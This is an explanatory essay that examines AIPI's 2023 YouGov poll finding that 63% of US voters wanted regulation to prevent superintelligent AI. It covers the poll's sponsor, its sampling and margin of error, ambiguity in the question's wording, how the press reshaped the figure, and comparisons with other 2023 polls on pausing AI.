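# The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll on preventing superintelligent AI

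## What the September 2023 poll asked and found

In September 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,118 US voters whether regulation should aim to prevent AI superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. PC Gamer reported in *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* that 63% said yes, 16% said no and 21% did not know. YouGov ran the survey for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new US think tank that polls the public and campaigns for caution on AI.

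Press accounts of the poll often used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as if it meant superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most mental tasks. A system that did most office work as well as a competent professional would count as AGI but fall far short of superintelligence, so a voter could welcome AGI and still object to superintelligence. PC Gamer said the question was "specifically" about AGI, although the answer it reported concerns superintelligence.

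AI companies had already declared AGI a goal. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Lazar and Pascal argue in *AGI and Democracy* that the builders of the most advanced systems are explicitly and aggressively trying to build AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta among the companies that had openly said they were racing towards expert-level or superhuman AI.

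The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had also started the year's main public argument about slowing AI development. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. More than 33,700 people signed, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. A pause is a temporary halt to developing more advanced AI, usually until developers meet some safety condition. AIPI's question, at least as the press reported it, went further than a pause.

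### The institute behind the poll

AIPI launched in August 2023 with its first YouGov survey, which it gave to Axios. *Exclusive poll*, the Axios article, described the institute as favouring a cautious approach to AI deployment. The research group AI Impacts lists polls in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, last updated January 2024) and marks AIPI's entries with a warning that the institute is a "pro-caution advocacy organization".

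The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) was open about its advocacy. In a press release of 19 September 2023, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, it wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that AIPI would fill the role. It wanted to show that the public has valid concerns about AI, and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also conceded that AI was less salient than other political issues, meaning that AI mattered less to people than those issues when no pollster had raised it. AIPI's launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), promised advocacy for "guardrails and oversight" on the development of superintelligence. By June 2026, AIPI was describing itself more mildly, in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), as an institute that "conducts independent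 research and polling".

AIPI commissioned the survey with an aim in mind, and a sponsor with an aim can influence which subjects a poll covers, how the questions are worded and which results lead a press release. This doesn't make the answers false. YouGov collected them, and AIPI's releases linked to the detailed results.

Before co-founding AIPI, executive director Daniel Colson co-founded Reserve, which offers financial services in high-inflation countries, and CampusPA, a personal-assistant company. Colson also researched military theory and catastrophic risk. Colson did not treat AIPI's polling as a demand to stop AI altogether, telling TIME in 2024 that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option" and that people overwhelmingly wanted development with guardrails.

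### How YouGov ran the survey

YouGov interviewed the 1,118 voters online in English from 2 to 6 September 2023, and AIPI gave the margin of error as ±3.2 percentage points. The same details appear in AIPI's 19 September release and in its 13 September release, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. Both releases draw on a single survey, although AIPI called one its second poll and the other its third set of data.

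The releases describe the sample only as "online respondents". YouGov usually draws respondents from an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take online surveys. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a survey of US adults, describes how the company builds a national sample from such a panel. It first draws a random sample of people from the American Community Survey, a very large government survey, balanced by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. It then finds panel members who resemble those people and interviews them instead. Finally, it weights the answers by most of the same traits and by past voting and party identification. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes much the same procedure, but with weights based on a more recent election.

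Weighting means counting some answers more than others. Suppose people without a degree make up 60% of voters but only 50% of those interviewed. Each of their answers then counts 1.2 times and each graduate's answer 0.8 times. Weighting corrects only for the traits on the list. People who join survey panels spend a lot of time online, and if that makes them more or less favorable to AI than other voters of the same age, education and politics, the weights will not correct for it.

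AI Impacts lists the pollster as YouGov Blue, a division that served Democratic and progressive clients. AIPI names only YouGov in its releases, so the attribution to YouGov Blue rests on AI Impacts' list. If YouGov Blue did run the poll, that probably affected who advised on the questions more than who answered them.

### Delay or prevent

Neither September release lists the 63% among its findings. The first leads with open-sourcing and the second with liability. Both link to toplines (results for the whole sample) and crosstabs (results for subgroups such as parties), but neither prints the superintelligence question or splits the answers by party. AIPI gave the result to Vox, and the wording circulated from there in fragments. Some are in PC Gamer's report, which credits Vox. Others are in a rewrite of the Vox article on another site, headed *A recent poll reveals that 63% of Americans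 believe AI regulation should...*

| Where the wording appears | What it has regulation do |
|---|---|
| PC Gamer, on the subject of the question | "have the goal of delaying super intelligence" |
| PC Gamer, on the statement 63% agreed with | "aim to actively prevent AI superintelligence" |
| PC Gamer, headline | prevent it "from ever being achieved" |
| Rewrite of the Vox article, main text | "actively strive to hinder" its emergence |

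These fragments do not establish the exact wording, which matters because "delay" and "prevent" mean different things. Under a delay, superintelligence may still be built, but later. Prevention means keeping it from being built at all, at least while the regulation stands. A voter who wants ten more years of safety research and then superintelligence should support a delay but oppose prevention. Hardly anyone would support prevention but oppose a delay, so a question about delay should draw more support.

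If YouGov asked about delaying superintelligent AI and reporters changed the verb to "prevent", 63% overstates support for prevention. If respondents saw the words "actively prevent", 63% measures support for prevention, and support for a delay was probably higher still. The question may also have introduced delay as its subject but offered prevention as the only way to say yes, leaving voters who wanted a delay with no better answer. Both accounts use "actively", which is an odd enough word that a reporter is unlikely to have invented it. This is only slight evidence that the question asked about prevention, since both accounts drew on Vox.

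The fragments also omit any text that preceded the question. AI Impacts notes that respondents read brief arguments before answering the item on open-sourcing, and a later AI Policy Institute questionnaire, *AIPI Survey*, presents supporters' and detractors' arguments before asking for a view. A similar introduction to the superintelligence question could have moved the result in either direction, depending on how persuasively it presented each side.

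Every reported version of the question is about the goal of regulation rather than a ban (a legal prohibition on developing a stated kind of AI). A voter could endorse that goal and have in mind licences, limits on computing power, or no particular policy.

### What the margin of error covers

For a simple random sample, in which every voter has the same chance of selection, the usual 95% margin of error is

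$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of people and *p* the share giving an answer. Pollsters set *p* to 0.5, which makes the margin as wide as it can be. With 1,118 people the result is ±2.9 points. AIPI reported ±3.2, and the likeliest reason for the gap is weighting: when some answers count more than others, the sample carries less information than its size suggests. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance. Here it comes to (3.2 / 2.93)², or about 1.19, as if YouGov had interviewed roughly 940 voters at random.

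That is a small allowance compared with similar surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for 1,330 adults, which raises the margin of error from ±2.7 to ±3.5 points. YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), from two weeks before the AIPI survey, gives ±3.6 for 1,000 adults, which implies a design effect of about 1.35. AIPI's own June 2026 poll gives ±4.2 for 1,007 likely voters, which implies about 1.85. Even with a design effect of 1.85, the September 2023 margin would have been only about ±4 points, too small to put the 63% majority in doubt.

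So chance in the draw does not explain the result. At ±3.2 the yes share lies between about 60% and 66%. (Strictly, the formula assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel does not provide, so the range also depends on the matching and weighting having worked.)

Excluding the don't-knows changes the split from 63–16 to about 80–20 (63/79 to 16/79). That sounds far more decisive, but it assumes that the undecided fifth would split like everyone else. If all of them were opposed, the result would be 63% to 37%, still a clear majority.

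Neither calculation removes the doubt about wording. The margin of error describes how much the figure would vary if YouGov asked a different 1,118 voters the same question. It doesn't cover any effect of the verb in that question, which would remain even with a million voters. Excluding the "don't know" answers only changes the total used to calculate the percentage who said yes.

It is also uncertain how firmly the people who answered yes held that view. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that ran its own AI poll that April, warned that questions on unfamiliar topics can produce "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot because someone has asked. Superintelligence may well be such a topic. PC Gamer's writer suspected that it makes the average person think of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. AIPI itself simplified the same survey's question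 on open-sourcing because most respondents would not know what a model's "weights" are, and it acknowledged "a slight cost of technical precision".

### The rest of the survey

The poll included many questions about restricting AI besides the one on superintelligence. The figures below come from AIPI's two September releases, except those in the last row, which PC Gamer reported.

| Question | Result |
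|---|---|
| Make AI companies liable for harms from their technology | 73% for, 11% against |
| Restrict the power of AI models | 67% for |
| Open-source powerful AI models, so that anyone can run or adapt them | 23% for, 47% against |
| Err on the side of caution, or avoid losing benefits through too much caution | 71% to 29% |
| Keep AI from bad actors, or provide its benefits to everyone | 65% to 22% |
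| Focus on powerful unknown threats, or on weaker known ones | 46% to 22% |
| Create a government body to audit AI | 64% for, 14% against |
| Require a board seat for government regulators at AI companies | 66% for |
| Make political advertisements disclose their use of AI | 77% for, 10% against |
| Restrict Chinese companies' access to US cloud computing | 73% for, 9% against |
| Expand access to AI education, research and training | 55% for, 24% against |

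The 63% is not unusual, since similar or larger majorities supported nearly every form of control in the poll. This suggests that the answer on superintelligence partly reflected a general wish for caution rather than a judgement about superintelligence in particular. But opposition to open-sourcing fell short of a majority, with 30% taking neither side, and most respondents liked the one listed proposal to spread AI skills.

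The percentages do not all have the same base. The two sides of the caution question add up to 100%, so it apparently had no "don't know" option, and people without a view had to pick a side. Its 71% is therefore best compared with the 80% on the superintelligence question after excluding undecided respondents. This comparison is still rough, because people who have to choose may split differently from those who volunteer an answer.

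AIPI also tested the argument that the United States should build AGI before its rivals do. Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”* (2023) quotes Vox's summary of that argument, that it is better for "us" to have it than "them". AIPI asked the question in more than one version, and a majority rejected the argument every time, according to the rewrite of the Vox article, which gives neither percentages nor wordings. In the release of 19 September, Colson similarly described voters as concerned about AI advancement "but not about the U.S falling behind China". The same voters backed restrictions on Chinese access to American cloud computing by 73% to 9%. They may have wanted powerful AI held back everywhere, but the results are equally consistent with voters who had never thought about a race and simply saw no reason to help a rival.

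## How the result was reported and used to argue for a pause

Vox published the result in September 2023 under the headline "AI that's smarter than humans? Americans say a firm 'no thank you.'" Its writer, senior reporter Sigal Samuel, had already argued for slowing AI down. Samuel mentioned having done so five months earlier in an August article on AIPI's first poll (reposted in garbled form on another site as *Popular assessment on AI. Most Americans want slow down*). The September article continued that argument and used the poll as one of its premises.

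According to the rewrite of the article, *A recent poll reveals that 63% of Americans believe AI regulation should*, Samuel wrote that a few chief executives had decided to build AGI without asking the public, despite enormous risks, and that the policy debate was mostly about how to control a superhuman system rather than whether to build one. Yet most voters AIPI polled wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. Samuel concluded that building AGI is a political choice that needs democratic input and oversight.

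Samuel blamed "technological solutionism", the belief that technology can solve humanity's deepest problems, for letting the tech industry gain so much power. AGI enthusiasts promised cures for diseases, cleaner energy and higher productivity. In a passage that Mind Matters quoted, Samuel replied that Americans had "learned a thing or two from the past decade in tech", especially from social media, and that AI executives themselves warned of mass unemployment.

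The conclusion doesn't depend much on the 63%. If a technology could harm everyone, everyone has some claim to a say in it, even if 63% of voters had wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. The poll adds a reason to think their say would matter, because voters would probably choose differently from the companies. Lazar and Pascal reach a similar position without this poll. They ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all, and warn that the public may lose its chance to shape the answer if it doesn't act now.

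Samuel also used the survey against the claim that the United States must build AGI before China does, since a majority had rejected every version of it that AIPI tested. TIME later reported another AIPI poll in which a large majority doubted that competition with China justified racing ahead without regulation at home. These results are decent evidence that the race argument doesn't persuade voters, but they can't show that it is wrong, because whether China would build superintelligence if the United States stopped depends on decisions in Beijing. Samuel answered the argument better by citing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which bound both the United States and the Soviet Union, so neither country gave the other a lead by holding back.

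### Direction and details

Colson told Samuel in 2023 that policymakers should ask voters what they want out of policy and "what direction do you want society to go in", but shouldn't take "the specifics of how to solve these problems" from them.

By that standard, the superintelligence question was sensible, since it concerned a goal and left the means open. Several other questions in the survey were about details, such as whether political advertisements should have to disclose their use of AI. The AI Policy Institute also promised that its polling would "provide crucial policy recommendations for policymakers", which fits poorly with Colson's advice. In AIPI's release on open-sourcing, though, Colson used even the detailed questions to judge voters' general attitude, and concluded that voters "express sympathy with caution and intervention".

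Direction and details are also harder to separate than Colson's distinction suggests. Whether someone supports preventing superintelligence depends partly on how likely they think a disaster is and whether they think prevention could work. If they changed their mind about either, they could switch sides without any change in their values.

### How the claim changed in later reports

The first change came in Vox's own headline, which referred to Americans rather than voters. Best of AI's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, a summary of the article, kept "American voters", while the rewrite attributed the 63% to "Americans". Voters are on average older and better educated than adults as a whole. According to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), younger people and people with degrees are more optimistic about AI. Voters' age would therefore tend to make them less optimistic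 than other adults, and their education more so, so the figure for all adults could have been somewhat higher or lower than 63%.

In October 2023, Mind Matters reported that "ordinary citizens" did not want superintelligence released, but it gave no figures. Its writer suggested only that "we" should perhaps slow down a little.

PC Gamer made bigger changes in 2024. The question was about the aim of regulation, but the magazine wrote in its headline that people wanted "government legislation" to keep superintelligence "from ever being achieved". Legislation is only one way to regulate, since an agency can often write rules under powers it already has, and the word "ever" made the aim permanent. PC Gamer also equated superintelligence with AGI, which extended the objection to less capable systems. It called the jury "definitely unanimous", although 37% of respondents had disagreed or said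 they didn't know.

80 Level, a site for game developers, summarized PC Gamer's story under the headline *Most of Surveyed Americans Do Not Want Super Intelligent AI*. The summary opened with "American voters" and "government regulation" but left out "ever". The headline didn't mention regulation. Many people dislike things they wouldn't ask the government to prevent, so not wanting superintelligence is a weaker position than the one AIPI asked about. 80 Level also reported that 69% wanted AI regulated as a "dangerous powerful technology", and it wrongly spelled out AGI as "Advanced General Intelligence".

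### What campaigners cited

Campaigners seem to have made little use of the 63%. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, collects polls that support its case in *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. The collection includes three results from the September survey, on liability, on restricting the power of models and on keeping AI from bad actors, but not the one on superintelligence. The entry repeats the subheading of AIPI's 19 September press release almost word for word. The release left out the superintelligence result, which probably explains why PauseAI did too.

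AIPI had given that result to Vox as an exclusive. *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*, a case study by the institute's publicity firm, Slingshot, describes regularly pitching polls as exclusives to widely read publications. An exclusive can lead to a long article in a large outlet, but campaigners compiling evidence may find a press release easier to copy from.

Other AIPI results were cited more widely. The forum post *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* based an argument on AIPI's finding that 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. An essay in Humanist Perspectives used AIPI's August poll, in which 82% preferred slowing down. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* repeated the finding that 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans wanted policy to prevent AI from "quickly reaching superhuman capabilities". PauseAI's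 list also includes a Sentience Institute poll in which 62.9% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. That figure also rounds to 63%, so a loose reference to "63% of Americans" could come from either that poll or AIPI's.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute described its own survey as, to its knowledge, the first large public survey specifically about American attitudes to AGI and superintelligence. The description may be fair, since AIPI had asked one such question among many on other subjects. But it also suggests that the 63% figure had not become a standard reference, even among people who campaign on superintelligence.

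By 2026, newer polls were available. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* considered what would happen if decisions about powerful AI were put to a vote, and cited a Pew study in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use and 10% were more excited than concerned. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported Senator Bernie Sanders's push for federal intervention alongside a poll from the same week.

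There is no good evidence that the 63% figure changed any policy. Slingshot says that AIPI's findings created a "permission structure" for policymakers, meaning they made it politically safer to support regulation. It also says that the firm gained the attention of numerous House and Senate offices. But Slingshot was advertising its own work. It names no bill or vote that the polls affected, and it doesn't include the Vox article in the coverage it lists as results.

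### From preventing superintelligence to pausing AI

Someone can want superintelligence prevented without wanting to halt present development, because they may think superintelligence is decades away or that companies can safely keep improving their systems up to some threshold. AIPI and YouGov also asked about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", and AI Impacts reports the result as 49% in favour and 25% against. Support was 14 points lower than for preventing superintelligence, so if the two samples held similar views, at least one voter in seven wanted superintelligence prevented but did not support the pause. The size of the gap is uncertain because support for a pause varied with the wording of the question. AI Impacts interpreted the 2023 polls overall as showing that most people supported a pause on some AI development but did not support a ban on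 AI.

The answer also doesn't show which law respondents would support. In the AIPI results on PauseAI's list, 70% supported preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities, but only 49% supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. Part of the difference may come from the word "quickly", since it is easier to object to speed than to superhuman AI itself, but some people who liked the goal probably didn't like the treaty.

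None of the reported fragments of the superintelligence question mentions what voters would give up, such as medical advances or economic growth. AIPI (2026) later wrote that pollsters had rarely measured the public's preferences on AI oversight against the tradeoffs involved. People see both good and harm in the technology. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 65.9% that it will let humanity "push beyond its current limits". At least a quarter must have agreed with both statements. These respondents might support preventing superintelligence in the abstract but change their minds when told what they would give up.

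People might still support regulating AI after hearing arguments against it. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey in which majorities of both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but still favoured five proposals under consideration in Congress. Those proposals would regulate AI domestically, which is a much smaller step than halting development. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

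An advocate of a pause can fairly use the 63% to show that most voters share the aim of preventing superintelligent AI. But an opinion poll cannot show that halting present development is a good way to pursue that aim. That requires a separate argument, mostly about technology and international politics.

### The argument from consent

Samuel returned to the subject in October 2024, this time asking whether the public had consented to AGI. Replying to one of three objections, Samuel wrote that polling shows "most Americans do not want AGI". If that claim is based on the 2023 question, Samuel repeated two of the press's substitutions, replacing voters with Americans and superintelligence with AGI.

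Some people say the public has consented to AI by using it, since ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months of its launch and nobody forced them to sign up. Samuel replied that consent has to be informed, and that many users don't know, for example, how much energy these systems consume. People also feel pressure to use technology because they fear falling behind at work. Even if using a chatbot counts as consent to that chatbot, it isn't consent to building AGI.

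The last reply is much better than the other two, which set too strict a standard for consent. Most people buy cars and phones under some pressure and without knowing all the costs, and we don't usually conclude that they never agreed to the purchase. Requiring informed consent also weakens the case based on the poll, because it discounts an uninformed "no" as much as an uninformed "yes". But people can hardly consent to a project they have never heard of. In a 2024 survey by the research firm Public First, 44% of Americans said they had not known that leading AI labs aimed to create superintelligence, and just 23% thought trying to create it was a good idea.

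Samuel's distinction between "narrow" AI, built for a specific task, and AGI has a problem. Samuel's examples of useful narrow AI included copy-editing and writing code from plain English, but people mostly use general-purpose chatbots for those tasks. The makers of those chatbots use the income to develop more capable models, so customers may be helping to fund that work even if they want only the product and don't endorse the work itself.

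A year later, Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and five Nobel laureates were among those who signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Under this condition, developers would have to show that the public approves, instead of critics having to show that it objects. The 16% who opposed prevention in 2023 are far too few to count as strong buy-in. The statement doesn't say how anyone would measure buy-in. A poll would be a limited measure, since respondents choose among answers that someone else has written and have no part in the decision that follows. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* similarly criticises two forecasts of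 AI's future for treating the public as a population to protect or an audience to mobilise while a few people decide.

The second objection is that the public knows too little to tell inventors what to do. People who make it usually quote a line doubtfully attributed to Henry Ford, that customers would have asked for faster horses. Samuel answered that earlier inventors could hardly have consulted the public before mass communication existed, and that the printing press and the telegraph never threatened to wipe out humanity. Governments negotiated treaties on weapons that did. Samuel accepted that most people don't understand how AI works but, drawing on Colson's distinction, argued that they can still say whether some kinds of AI shouldn't exist.

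Some evidence suggests that people who know more about AI still want it controlled. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that frequent users, people in the tech industry and people who rated their own knowledge highly tended to support regulation much as others did, though they were more open to involving tech companies. Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, reported that Americans' familiarity with AI and their negative feelings about it had risen together, but despite the title, this doesn't show that one caused the other. People also don't learn much about superintelligence from using today's products. AI Impacts cites three surveys in which 6%, 10% and 22% of people thought AI was already smarter than humans, and anyone who believes that may have had something quite different in mind when AIPI asked about superintelligence. The ignorance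 objection is therefore some reason not to treat the 63% as a considered judgement. It is a weaker reason not to ask the public at all, because engineers aren't specially qualified to decide for everyone else how much risk to accept for how much benefit.

Finally, some people argue that nobody can stop technological progress. Samuel called this a myth and pointed to human cloning, which scientists could have pursued and largely haven't, and to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which barred countries from stationing nuclear weapons in orbit. Samuel also cited the researchers behind the 1975 Asilomar conference, who organised a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the 2023 article, the political theorist Elke Schwarz had made the same point about AGI, calling its development a political choice. The AI Now Institute's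 *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk from AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

Samuel's examples refute the claim that restraint is impossible, but they are less encouraging about how well it would work for AI. Cloning a person offers little profit, whereas companies and governments expect enormous gains from more capable AI. The Asilomar researchers let most of their experiments resume under safety rules, so their case is a better precedent for a pause than for permanent prevention. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 despite the ban on editing human embryos for reproduction, another of Samuel's examples. The world could withstand that violation, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as Samuel feared, a single violation might be enough to defeat the purpose of a ban.

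## How answers changed with the wording in other 2023 polls

The closest result to AIPI's 63% comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, in which 62.9% of respondents who had an opinion supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. The Sentience Institute, which studies public attitudes to AI and to whether AI could have feelings, questioned 1,099 US adults for the survey between May and July (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 2023). AIPI's 63% is a share of all respondents, including the 21% who didn't know. Without them it is about 80%, so on the same basis the ban had roughly 17 points less support than the goal of preventing superintelligence.

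Part of that gap may come from the word "ban", and part from asking adults instead of voters. The researchers also left AGI undefined, so respondents had to decide what it meant. Their median guess was that AGI would arrive in two years and superintelligence in five, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. A more drastic proposal was just as popular as the ban, with 64% supporting a global ban on data centres big enough to train AI smarter than humans. Either people who wanted the ban also accepted a means of enforcing it, or they were reacting to "smarter than humans" and paid little attention to the rest.

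### From slowing down to stopping

In most other polls, support fell as the proposed measure became more drastic. AIPI's July 2023 survey shows this best because the same 1,001 voters answered every version, so differences between samples can't explain the results. The figures are from AI Impacts.

| What AIPI put to voters in July 2023 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly and deliberately, or speed up (after brief arguments) | 82% | 8% |
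| Slow down AI development and deployment, or do both more quickly | 72% | 12% |
| It would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly | 62% | 26% |
| A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

(The AI Policy Institute gave the opposition in the second row as 8% in its press release. It may have taken that number from the first row.)

At least 23% of these voters preferred slowing down but didn't support the enforced pause. Slowing down could mean a few months of extra testing, which is a much smaller step than a legal halt.

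The 72% also depends on the options, because AIPI had voters choose between slower and faster development, with no option for the current pace. Public First offered that option in March, and 33% wanted to slow down, 11% to accelerate and 39% to carry on at about the same pace. In the AIMS survey, 49% thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. Many of AIPI's 72% might therefore have chosen the current pace if AIPI had offered it, although Public First's poll was four months older.

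In AIPI's October poll of 1,132 registered voters, 70% supported preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities, but only 49% supported an international treaty banning smarter-than-human AI. Opposition rose much less, from 14% to 20% according to PauseAI. The other 15 points of the drop went to neither side, so the treaty seems to have made people hesitate more than object. PauseAI also lists a British YouGov poll in which support fell less, from 74% for having the government prevent the quick creation of superhuman AI to just over 60% for a global treaty.

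Only one of these proposals, a ban on new research into AI, met with more opposition than support. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports that 24% of the 2,052 adults in Public First's poll thought the ban was a good idea, and AI Impacts reports that 48% thought it was a bad idea. Such a ban would stop work on medical AI as well as on superintelligence, and people in the same poll favoured AI diagnosis in hospitals and doctors' offices by 47% to 22%. They also favoured a new regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration by 50% to 23%. The opposition to a ban counts against reading the 63% as support for stopping AI.

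### Asking about the same six-month pause

Pollsters asked repeatedly about the six-month pause proposed in the March open letter, so those questions are the best case for separating the effect of wording from other influences on the answers.

| Poll, 2023 | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing | 57% | 22% |
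| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April | Technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question on 3 April. The question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", but it included no opposing arguments. Critics suspected that this had pushed people towards yes. A week later YouGov tested this by randomly giving 1,000 adult citizens one of three wordings. The version with no arguments got 57% support (AI Impacts lists it as 58%).

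The one-sided message doesn't explain eight of the 12 points between 69% and 57%, because the original wording got only 61% when the second poll repeated it word for word. Chance is unlikely to explain all eight points either, since about 333 people saw each version and the margin of error for a group that size is about ±5 points.

The polls also differed in other ways. In the first, people had just answered a question about whether AI would become more intelligent than humans. In the second, they had already considered nine ways humanity might end, from nuclear war to alien invasion, and perhaps AI seemed less urgent by comparison. Another difference was that the second sample included only citizens. Fading news coverage of the letter is a weaker explanation, because support was back at 69% when Pauketat and colleagues reused YouGov's original text between May and July.

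YouGov concluded that wording had "little effect", but its experiment was too small to establish that. With groups of 333, the margin of error on the difference between two wordings is about ±7 points, so the message could have added several points without the test detecting it. The experiment's best estimate is the four-point gap between 57% and 61%, which could easily be chance.

Rethink Priorities got the lowest figure. Elsey and Moss (2023) told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than 1,000, and that "other technology leaders" disagreed. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, they suggested that this more neutral framing might explain the lower support. Yet YouGov's balanced version also included critics and got 60%. The disagreement may have carried more weight coming from technology leaders than from YouGov's unnamed critics.

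Elsey and Moss also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, and another 4% said they didn't know. In YouGov's balanced version, 20% took neither side, so the neutral option can account for at most four of the nine points between the two polls. The rest could come from differences in the polls' text or in the people surveyed. Elsey and Moss recruited 2,444 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for small payments, and used a statistical model to adjust the answers to reflect the US population. YouGov used its own panel and weights.

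Support for the pause ranged from 51% to 69%, and wording explains only part of that range. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version. YouGov's later polls fit the pattern, with 56% in favour in June and 58% in August. If the superintelligence question is as sensitive as this one, another pollster could have found support below 50% without any change in public opinion, but supporters would probably still have far outnumbered opponents.

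### Do people just agree?

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which is known as agreement bias. The AIMS survey by Pauketat and colleagues allows a direct test of this because it included both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". Of those with an opinion, 71% agreed with the first version and 37% with the second. That adds up to 108%, so some people must have agreed with both.

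Let *a* be the share who agreed with both statements, *s* the share who agreed only with the supportive one, *o* the share who agreed only with the opposing one, and *d* the share who agreed with neither. If the same people answered both, then

$$s + a = 71, \qquad o + a = 37, \qquad s + o + a + d = 100$$

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives *a* = 8 + *d*, so at least 8% agreed with both. Agreement bias inflated the 71%, but subtracting the second equation from the first gives *s* − *o* = 34. Consistent supporters therefore outnumbered consistent opponents by 34 points, however large *a* is.

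No one seems to have published a reversed version of AIPI's question. If 8% of its voters would have said yes to anything, removing them leaves 55% saying yes and 16% saying no. The 8% is a minimum, but the true share would have to reach 47% to eliminate the lead.

In June, Rethink Priorities used two formats to ask about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. According to AI Impacts, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed in one format, while 58% supported it and 22% opposed it in the other. The format made little difference, but neither version reversed the statement, so this is weaker evidence than the reversed AIMS item.

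### Opinions on a subject few had considered

The pseudo-opinions that Rethink Priorities warned about can change a good deal depending on what respondents are shown. The clearest 2023 example is estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The median estimate was 1% over the next hundred years in Public First's poll, and 15% by 2100 in Rethink Priorities' June poll. Public First had respondents choose from six options, of which 1% was the third lowest. The polls were within three months of each other, so a gap this large is unlikely to reflect a real difference in belief.

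YouGov found something similar within a single poll. Early on, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. When YouGov later named nuclear weapons as a cause, 66% were concerned. The first question already covered nuclear weapons, so the second should not have drawn more concern. Simply naming a threat seems to have made people more worried.

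Random answers, though, would have split about evenly between yes and no, while the pause questions repeatedly produced large majorities among those who chose a side. The answers also fit with people's other beliefs. Elsey and Moss found more support for a pause among those who worried about AI or expected it to do harm, and especially strong opposition among those who expected more good than harm. In YouGov's April experiment, people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause, more likely to oppose one, and much less likely to be unsure. People without a settled view of superintelligence probably answered from the general wish for caution seen throughout AIPI's September survey.

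### Did the sponsor matter?

Three organisations polled people on the Center for AI Safety's statement in June and July 2023, which allows a rough comparison of AIPI's surveys with others. In YouGov's own poll, 55% agreed and 18% disagreed. The figures were 59% and 26% for Rethink Priorities, and 70% and 11% for AIPI. YouGov also carried out the AIPI survey, so the 15-point difference in agreement between its own poll and AIPI's was not due to a different polling company.

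The surrounding questions might explain the difference. AIPI's July survey included many items on the dangers of AI, and voters who had just thought about several of them may have been more willing to agree. AIPI also polled voters, whereas the other two polled all adults, and its survey came about six weeks later. None of this requires bad faith, but it is reasonable to expect AIPI's figures to run high. If the superintelligence result shifted by as much as YouGov's figures differed from AIPI's, 63% to 16% would become 48% to 23%, no longer a majority but still a lead of about two to one.

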